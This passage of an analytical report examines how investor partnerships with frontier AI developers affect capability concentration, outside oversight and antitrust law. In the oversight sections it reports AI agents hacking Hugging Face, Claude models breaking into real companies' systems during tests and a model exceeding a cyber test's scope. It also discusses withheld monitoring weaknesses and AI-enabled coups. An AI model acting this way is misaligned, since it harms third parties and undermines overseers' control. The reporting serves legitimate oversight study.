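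Partnerships can also lower prices. When a developer and an application company each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A company that gets the model at cost can leave one out, as Microsoft can with Copilot because it uses OpenAI's models for free. This saving comes from Microsoft's own access, so it would be just as large if every other company could buy the models too.

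## Do the partnerships concentrate capability?

Partnerships can concentrate control of powerful AI even if no investor ever refuses to supply a rival. That would happen if a few companies came to provide every leading developer's computing capacity, own its shares and sell its models.

Capability concentration means that few independent groups have the strongest AI, or that everyone else has to use something much weaker. Writers on the subject often have different things in mind, so it helps to keep four measures apart:

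- Developers: how many companies under separate control make models close to the best.
- Infrastructure: how much of the world's AI computing capacity and cloud business the largest companies hold.
- Insider gap: how far selected users are ahead of the public, in months or test scores.
- Shareholder overlap: how many developers have the same investors.

Concentration among model developers and concentration among cloud providers can move in opposite directions. If ten equally good developers all rented from one cloud provider, customers would have plenty of models to choose from, but that provider could raise the costs of all ten developers.

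### Developers at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and the next model, from Google, was eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

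Other tests produce a different order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although it did badly at software engineering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings based on votes by people who compare two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on this chess-style scale. With a 22-point lead, the higher-rated model wins only about 53 percent of comparisons.

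By these tests, only three or four American companies make models close to the best, but they keep overtaking each other. Microsoft's and Amazon's own models are not among the leaders.

The count also depends on what "independent" means. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is independent if that means having no shareholder that sells competing models. Both are if it means that no competitor controls them, since Anthropic's investors hold non-voting shares and the CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The first definition seems too strict, because both developers compete with their shareholders' models.

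### What outsiders can get, and when

The best-documented gap between insiders and other users is the Glasswing partners' head start with Mythos, which lasted at least nine weeks. By November, selected users had almost no lead over others except in a few subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

A company without the newest model can run an open-weight one instead. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months by October 2026. The UK's AI security institute had put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

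Open models appear to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar material. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with 60 percent private or held-out questions, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12.

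A lag in months can also hide how much better the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first closed model that reached the same score. By that method, the open model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 when Fable 5 scored 60.

The price of an AI capability falls quickly after a model first achieves it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, by 66 percent per quarter. At that rate, a buyer who waited two months would pay roughly half as much for the same performance. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium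 before competition and better technology remove it.

This helps customers who are satisfied with last year's capability more than it helps companies that compete on having the best model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of fixed performance fell more slowly, five- to ten-fold a year, while running frontier models became more expensive. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per index task, the most of the 73 models compared.

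These gaps depend little on equity. Developers decide when to release a model, and the open-weight lag would exist even if Amazon and Google had never bought a share. The exception is the gap created by Microsoft's right, under the October 2025 terms, to use models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use. Outsiders cannot measure that gap because those models never appear in rankings.

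### Computing capacity and distribution

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Each estimate is highly uncertain.

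In principle, a developer that fell out with its investor could rent AI computing capacity elsewhere, since frontier developers do not use most of it, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, for example, also rents from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Moving this much work would take a long time, however.

The cloud computing market has become slightly less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), using figures from Synergy Research Group, gives Amazon 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Their combined share was 61 percent, compared with 62 a year earlier. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' shares, which gives large companies more weight. These three companies' contribution to that sum fell from 1,410 to 1,293, because Amazon lost share and Google gained it. Anthropic entered the top ten with 2 percent, so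 it now competes with its investors for some of the same spending.

Ownership of data centres is concentrated mostly because they cost so much that few companies can build them. Meta is among the five largest owners even though it has no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. But the partnerships reinforce this concentration, because Anthropic's spending commitments guarantee Amazon, Google and Microsoft years of demand, which makes it safer for them to build more.

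### Overlapping shareholdings

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has a known stake only in Anthropic, and SoftBank only in OpenAI. Three competing cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) therefore own stakes in Anthropic, and two of them also own stakes in OpenAI.

Overlapping investments can spread access. A cloud provider that profits from two developers has good reason to sell both companies' models, as Amazon now does with OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI probably ended Microsoft's exclusive right to host the API. Anthropic has three cloud providers as shareholders, so any one of them would also find it difficult to get exclusive access to Claude, because the other two would object.

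Overlapping stakes can also weaken competition. Suppose Anthropic wins customers from OpenAI, and $100 million of profit moves with them. If Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and 6 percent of OpenAI, it would gain $8.6 million overall, compared with $14.6 million if it owned only the Anthropic stake. If the two developers instead started a price war that cost each of them $100 million, Amazon would lose $20.6 million, so it would prefer that they not compete on price.

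Investors' preferences matter only if investors can act on them. Salop and O'Brien's version of the concentration measure adds points for shared ownership only to the extent that the shared owners have some control. For Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic, the addition could be close to zero. Google's position is different because it sets Gemini's prices itself. Every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Claude costs Google 13.4 cents through its Anthropic shares, so Google has slightly less reason to undercut Claude. If Google and Anthropic each had 30 percent of the market, Google's stake would add about 120 points to the concentration measure, a modest amount.

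So far, there is little sign of softer competition. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, which could mean that the developers are avoiding a price war or that they are matching each other's cuts. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also equals GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Developers that had stopped competing would have little reason to cut prices or offer the same performance for less.

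Shared investors may be more of a problem as a channel for information. A cloud provider that serves two developers and owns part of each could learn both companies' demand forecasts, even without voting rights.

Nvidia, an investor in both leading independent developers, could soon also own Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share open models. It has agreed to buy the platform for about $13 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie the platform's users to Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia has pledged to keep it open to other companies' hardware. If Nvidia doesn't keep that pledge, it would control the main way of distributing alternatives to the two developers' models.

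### The economic argument

Market power in AI could hurt people who never buy a model. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports all its AI from one foreign company. That company charges each business a fixed access fee and a usage fee. The usage fee raises the cost of everything made with AI. The access fee makes it more expensive to start a business, so customers have fewer products to choose from.

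In the model, the ratio of people's real income with AI to their real income without it is the product of three ratios, for production costs, total income and variety. The variety ratio is (F ÷ (F + φ)) raised to the power α ÷ (σ − 1), where F is the ordinary fixed cost of running a business, φ is the access fee, α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, and σ is how readily customers switch between that sector's products. With invented values of φ = F, α = 0.4 and σ = 3, the variety ratio is 0.87, so the loss of variety alone makes real income 13 percent lower than it would otherwise be.

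Displaced workers can suffer what the paper calls "double harm". They lose their jobs when cheap AI arrives and move into other work, where the added competition for jobs pushes wages down. If the AI company later raises its fees, goods become more expensive, but the old jobs do not come back. As a monopolist, the company generally charges as much as businesses will pay before they stop using AI. If a government caps only one of the fees, the company raises the other.

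This argument applies to market power from any source. The model has no investors or partnerships, and it assumes a single supplier, unlike the market in November 2026, when three companies were within five points of each other. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models and fast followers could restrain prices, and that cutting profits too much might discourage new models. Equity would be relevant to the argument if shared owners made several developers behave more like one.

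### The political argument

Like Athey and Scott Morton, Korinek and Vipra (2024) base their case on scale. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, they argue that the costs of computing power, data and skilled staff favour large developers, which may lead to a more concentrated market. They warn that with more transformative AI, economic dominance could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power".

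Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, focus on who can use the systems. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. AI that can do their work would remove that check. A few people with exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else has could use it to plan, develop weapons or break into other people's computers. One remedy they propose is sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

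By that standard, an investor with extensive access rights is partly a safeguard. If Microsoft could also use OpenAI's strongest internal models, OpenAI's leaders would not have sole use of them. But two companies with a financial interest in each other are a weak substitute for several independent parties, and the public would still know nothing about the models. The more basic risk is inside the developer, whose staff use new models before any partner does. That risk would exist even without outside shareholders.

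A nine-week lead like the Glasswing partners' is probably far too short to concentrate capability at the current pace of AI progress. It would matter much more if AI sped up AI research, because a developer could then improve its systems a great deal before others caught up.

### Did investors create competitors to Google?

The main defence of the partnerships is that without them, Google might have had the frontier largely to itself. Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, and it designs its own chips. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The company could hardly have grown so fast without investors. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above Google on Artificial Analysis's index, though they mostly used rented hardware.

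The defence of the partnerships is convincing about the money but weaker on the terms attached to it. SoftBank, for example, invested in OpenAI without any publicly known access to its technology. xAI competed seriously while owning most of the computing capacity it used, although it has since become part of SpaceX. Google also funded much of Anthropic's growth, so one of Google's strongest competitors is also one of its largest investments.

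The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* doubts that durable monopolies are likely, arguing that open-source components and ordinary contracts already give businesses broad access to AI. That fits the evidence for companies building ordinary applications. However, the think tank accepts that model development may remain concentrated.

Even without equity partnerships, the high cost of training would have kept the number of frontier developers small. Companies that could fund training from their own profits, such as Google and Meta, would have been the most likely to remain. The partnerships probably added two strong developers to that group, while making both depend on cloud providers that sell competing models.

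## Does investor access weaken outside oversight?

Because so few companies make the strongest models, much depends on external checks, including those by outside evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Investors could undermine these checks by using a model before anyone independent has tested it, keeping relevant facts in private contracts, or having leverage over the evaluators.

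Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, has had deeper and longer-lasting access to OpenAI's models than any evaluator. But there is little sign that evaluators get less access because investors get more, and the best-documented gaps in oversight come from developers' secrecy. The clearest case of investor access weakening oversight came in 2022, when Microsoft tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public without approval from the companies' joint safety board.

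### How much evaluators can see

Until recently, evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before it is released. Some evaluators have had earlier access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, that outside groups had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models in early 2026.

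Pressure to give evaluators deeper access grew after a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, work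 under tighter terms.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, each of which has its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking at whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
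- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors get source code, training data and unreleased models, but only as far as their task requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,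 2026).

The UK's AISI tests models by agreement with developers. In 2026 it tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report on the incident in August.

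### Investors and evaluators compared

The table compares these terms with Microsoft's rights in OpenAI, which are better documented than any other investor's. Amazon's and Google's rights to see Anthropic's technology are still undisclosed.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early models | New products first; under the October 2025 terms, also models built only for research or internal use | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff have | Selected unreleased models and training checkpoints | Models the developer agrees to supply |
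| Weights or internals | Rights to weights, architecture and fine-tuning code through 2032 | Extent undisclosed | Goodfire analyses internals; others see what their task needs | Undisclosed; has tested with safeguards off |
| Embedded staff | The FTC found embedded engineers in at least one partnership, which it did not name | Six people | Yes, for limited periods: four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | None known |
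| Internal documents | OpenAI must disclose certain information; the CMA blacked out what | Private risk reports and other non-public data | Technical documents and data, but not internal messages | Undisclosed |
| Right to publish | None known | Yes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Yes; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | Has published its own findings |
| Who can end it | No early exit publicly known before 2032 | Anthropic, according to critics | Lapses when the agreed work ends | The developer can stop supplying models |

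Microsoft can enforce its access by contract, while an evaluator has access only as long as the developer wants to provide it. Gyges (2026) makes this objection most strongly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

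Evaluators have the advantage of being able to tell the public what they found. Investors have no duty to do so and usually have a financial reason to keep quiet, so the two kinds of access are hard to rank. If Microsoft learned of a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the public might never hear about it, whereas METR could at least report that a problem existed.

### What withheld evidence hides

Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August but gave METR the full version. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low as of July. Three METR staff members assessed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

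Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do much damage, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

The examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld specific monitoring weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a decent reason, since a misaligned model could exploit a published list of them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for the company's convenience without help from someone who has read both versions.

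METR did this review under older, weaker terms than the October ones. It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

More access has not always given the public more evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

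Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but most readers would not guess from the public wording how close the figure was to two. In a companion review (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

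In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that a trusted evaluator's verdict is not enough, because the science is too unsettled for outsiders to rely on anyone's judgement. She says other scientists need the underlying evidence to form their own views and to tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep information from other model developers, which include its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As partners, though, these companies may have contractual rights to some of that information. Anthropic may therefore be withholding things from the public that its largest shareholders already know, and outsiders cannot check whether this is so.

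### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In principle, this gave Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, a way to stop a dangerous launch. But the board's members came from the two companies that would profit from the launch, so it did not provide outside oversight.

In the best-known test of the joint board, Microsoft ran a trial of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. The trial used an early version of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had.

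Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that OpenAI's directors heard about the trial from an employee. Altman had also told them that the joint board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the features.

In the one documented case of a partner deploying a frontier model before the agreed checks, the public in India was using a version of GPT-4 before its launch. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations "prior to deployment" since that launch, but it is unclear how far the outside tests had got when people in India were already using the model. Evaluators who rely on the developer's release date can miss an earlier release by a partner.

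The Indian trial shows a failure to enforce a rule more than a flaw in shared review. A board that could have delayed the trial and routinely told OpenAI's directors about breaches would have been useful. Neither company has published much about the board's later decisions. The October 2025 contract provides for "safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models built after AGI, but there is no public detail on who would apply them.

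Restricted releases create a similar timing problem. Many Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it. There is no evidence that this caused harm, but outsiders who didn't know about the model could hardly ask to test it.

### Contracts, clouds and conflicts of interest

Secret contracts leave a more basic gap, because they may determine who hears about a safety problem first. If the redacted clause on what OpenAI must disclose to Microsoft covers safety tests, Microsoft may know things that METR does not. No one has documented a case in which a hidden clause kept a safety finding from an evaluator. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the clauses are secret.

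The FTC could find out more because, unlike an evaluator, it can compel answers. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 into risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026) reports that the agency also plans to request information from METR. Whether the FTC will ask about the partnerships is unknown.

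Another worry is that safeguards differ between clouds. Microsoft runs its own content filters and abuse monitoring on OpenAI's models in Azure, and relaxes them for approved customers. Someone planning an attack could in theory spread the work over several clouds so that no single company saw the whole pattern. No one has documented an attacker doing this with a frontier model and escaping notice as a result.

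The known gaps were in the developers' own operations. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its monitoring also missed some of its internal use of AI agents. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic treats a misaligned model as less dangerous in customers' hands than inside the company. If that is right, the split between clouds is a secondary problem for misalignment risk, though it could still matter if customers deliberately misuse a model.

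Evaluators' independence is a more immediate concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard that evaluators should neither own part of the company they assess nor depend on it. Anthropic's own choices of evaluator already strain that standard. Accenture has a large business helping companies adopt Claude. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia, an Anthropic shareholder, has agreed to buy. A rule that covers only the evaluator's own holdings would miss this conflict, because Hugging Face's owner, not Hugging Face, would hold the Anthropic shares.

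OpenAI's choice of Goodfire also raises the question of whether the prospect of being bought could compromise an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is good evidence of independence, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a reason to please the developer.

METR's closest ties to AI companies are personal. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social connections to the companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

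METR's record is the best evidence on whether investor access weakens outside oversight. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. These criticisms do not suggest that METR was protecting Anthropic. There is no documented case of an investor pressing an evaluator to soften a finding.

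Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June 2026 is a documented case of officials relying on an investor for information. The White House could have judged the warning better if its own testers had already examined the model.

### Investors as scrutineers

Investors may also be good at spotting problems. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Investors have engineers who know the models well, computing capacity for large tests, and billions of dollars at risk if a developer causes a disaster. Few evaluators have comparable resources.

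Investors have mixed motives. A shareholder wants to avoid a catastrophe but also wants sales to continue, and a cloud provider that competes with the developer may exaggerate a flaw. Investors can also be poorly informed, as Microsoft was about Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023.

Evaluators have found problems that no investor is known to have raised. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, in transcripts that Anthropic noticed it had missed only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Having to show its records to an outsider seems to have improved Anthropic's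 checking. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Scrutiny works best when it comes from both investors and outside evaluators. Investors can test models at scale on real customers' problems, but someone without a stake in the developer has to be able to publish the results.

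### What the law requires of partner-only models

A developer cannot escape the main safety laws by limiting a model to a few partners. The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which includes supplying it for use in the course of business, even free of charge. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying a model to one company in Germany would be enough for it to apply.

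Developers of the most capable models then have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, though a voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use one, with exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. Unlike the evaluators in the table, the Commission has access that the developer cannot withdraw. The Cyprus News Agency reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026).

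The EU AI Act probably does not cover a model that only American partners use in the US, or one that a developer uses only internally. It therefore might not cover the internal OpenAI models that Microsoft has rights to under the October 2025 terms, as long as those models stay out of Europe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts a release to a single partner as deployment, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. Before or at release, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to involve any. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

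The California law exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exemption makes sense for testers, since a duty to publish first would prevent early testing. A partner that helps a developer adapt a model to the partner's own business might also claim the exemption, and the courts have not yet decided which uses qualify.

Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. The summaries are not public, but they give the state some view of systems that no customer can use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Congress could still override both laws. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a leaked federal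 bill that Anthropic drafted would have displaced much state law on the subject.

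## How have courts treated owners who could favour themselves?

No court appears to have issued a final judgment on whether a company that owns part of a frontier developer may use its stake to favour itself. US courts have faced the same question in cases involving paint, television, cancer tests and video games. The oldest of these cases is the most similar to the AI partnerships because the owner held only a minority of the shares.

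### Du Pont and General Motors

*United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned du Pont's stake in General Motors (GM). Du Pont had made large profits from explosives in the First World War and needed new markets. It already produced artificial leather, celluloid, paint and varnish, all of which carmakers bought. In December 1917 its treasurer, John Raskob, recommended buying $25 million of GM shares. He wrote that the stake would "undoubtedly secure for us the entire" GM business in those materials. Within about two years du Pont had spent $49 million and owned 23 percent of GM.

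J. A. Haskell, a former du Pont sales manager, became the GM vice-president in charge of its operations committee and tracked what GM's divisions bought from du Pont and its competitors. GM's main paint supplier expected to lose GM's business to du Pont and asked GM to buy it out, but du Pont bought it instead. By 1921 four of GM's eight operating divisions took all their paint and varnish from du Pont. Fisher Body, a GM subsidiary whose founders still ran it, resisted buying from du Pont for years. In 1947 du Pont supplied 68 percent of GM's finishes and 38.5 percent of its fabrics.

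The government sued in 1949, three decades after the purchase, and lost at trial. The trial judge found that du Pont did not control GM, that GM was free to buy elsewhere, and that 30 years without a restraint of trade made a future one unlikely. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to two.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits buying "the whole or any part" of another company's shares if the effect may be to harm competition. The majority held that this covers a supplier buying into its customer, although the government had not used the law that way in 35 years. It also held that courts should judge the effect at the time the government sues. A stake that was harmless when du Pont bought it could therefore become unlawful as GM grew from about 11 percent of US car production to more than two-fifths of sales.

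Du Pont could not use the exemption for shares bought "solely for investment", because Raskob's report showed another purpose. The government did not have to prove bad intent, and the majority accepted that executives at both companies had acted honestly. Du Pont's sales to GM were only 3.5 percent of all industrial finish sales, but the majority counted only finishes for cars.

The courts took four more years to settle on a remedy. The trial judge proposed letting du Pont keep the shares and pass the votes to its own shareholders. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961) rejected this, reasoning that people who owned both companies would still vote for GM to favour du Pont. Du Pont had to give up the shares, and EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* describes this as the largest forced divestiture under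 US antitrust law since 1911.

### What the case means for stakes in developers

Microsoft's last published stake in OpenAI, about 27 percent, was larger than du Pont's in GM. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but the statute covers any part of a company's share capital. The investment exemption also excludes shares the owner uses "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition. A cloud provider would struggle to claim the exemption if its own papers resembled Raskob's. FTC staff found that one company put a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnerships.

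Federal agencies can challenge old investments at any time, even ones they have already reviewed or never had to review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Many AI investments may never have required review. US companies must notify the agencies of purchases of voting shares above $133.9 million, but non-voting shares do not generally count. A stake in a company that is not a corporation needs a filing only if it gives the buyer control, and OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company until October 2025.

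The big difference is that du Pont sold paint to GM, which it part-owned. The equivalent in AI is a cloud provider selling computing capacity to a developer it part-owns, not reselling the developer's models. On the court's figures, du Pont's sales to GM were about a third of all the finishes carmakers bought. Google has about 44 percent of Anthropic's minimum commitments to its three cloud shareholders, the largest share. Even if the market consisted only of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Anthropic would account for about 27 percent of computing use on Epoch AI's estimates, so Google's sales to Anthropic would make up at most 12 percent of the market.

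Microsoft's old position looks much more like du Pont's. Until January 2025 it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI accounts for about 38 percent of computing use on the same rough measure. ChatGPT subscribers have sued Microsoft over that period. The exclusivity has since ended, which weakens any case for breaking up the shareholding now, because a court would look at the market at the time of the suit.

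The same rule can hurt the government's case in a fast-moving industry. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, made more than a decade earlier, because the agency had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

Du Pont is still good law, but it is nearly 70 years old, and the majority relied heavily on inference. Judges now expect an economic explanation of why an owner would hurt its rivals and evidence that it probably will.

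### AT&T and Time Warner

In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner for $85 billion. Time Warner's Turner division sold channels such as CNN and TNT to DirecTV's competitors. The Justice Department sued in 2017. It was the first vertical merger case the government had taken to a full trial in about 40 years.

The government argued that the merger would strengthen Turner's bargaining position, not that AT&T would stop supplying its competitors. If Turner and a rival distributor failed to agree on a price and the rival lost Turner's channels, some of the rival's customers would move to DirecTV. After the merger, Turner's owner would profit from that, so Turner could hold out for more money. Carl Shapiro, the government's economist, estimated the net effect on the average subscriber at less than 50 cents a month.

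The trial judge, Richard Leon, ruled for AT&T in June 2018. He thought Shapiro had overestimated how many customers would leave during a blackout and how many of them would choose DirecTV. AT&T also presented data from earlier combinations of channels and distributors, which showed no detectable price increase. Turner had offered about 1,000 distributors a seven-year promise to let an arbitrator settle any price dispute and to keep its channels on in the meantime. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019, noting that Shapiro's model did not take this promise into account.

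Turner's offer did not cover HBO, another Time Warner business. HBO became unavailable on Dish, a DirecTV competitor, in November 2018, and the dispute lasted until 2021. The government saw this as the conduct it had predicted, while AT&T blamed Dish.

### Illumina and Grail

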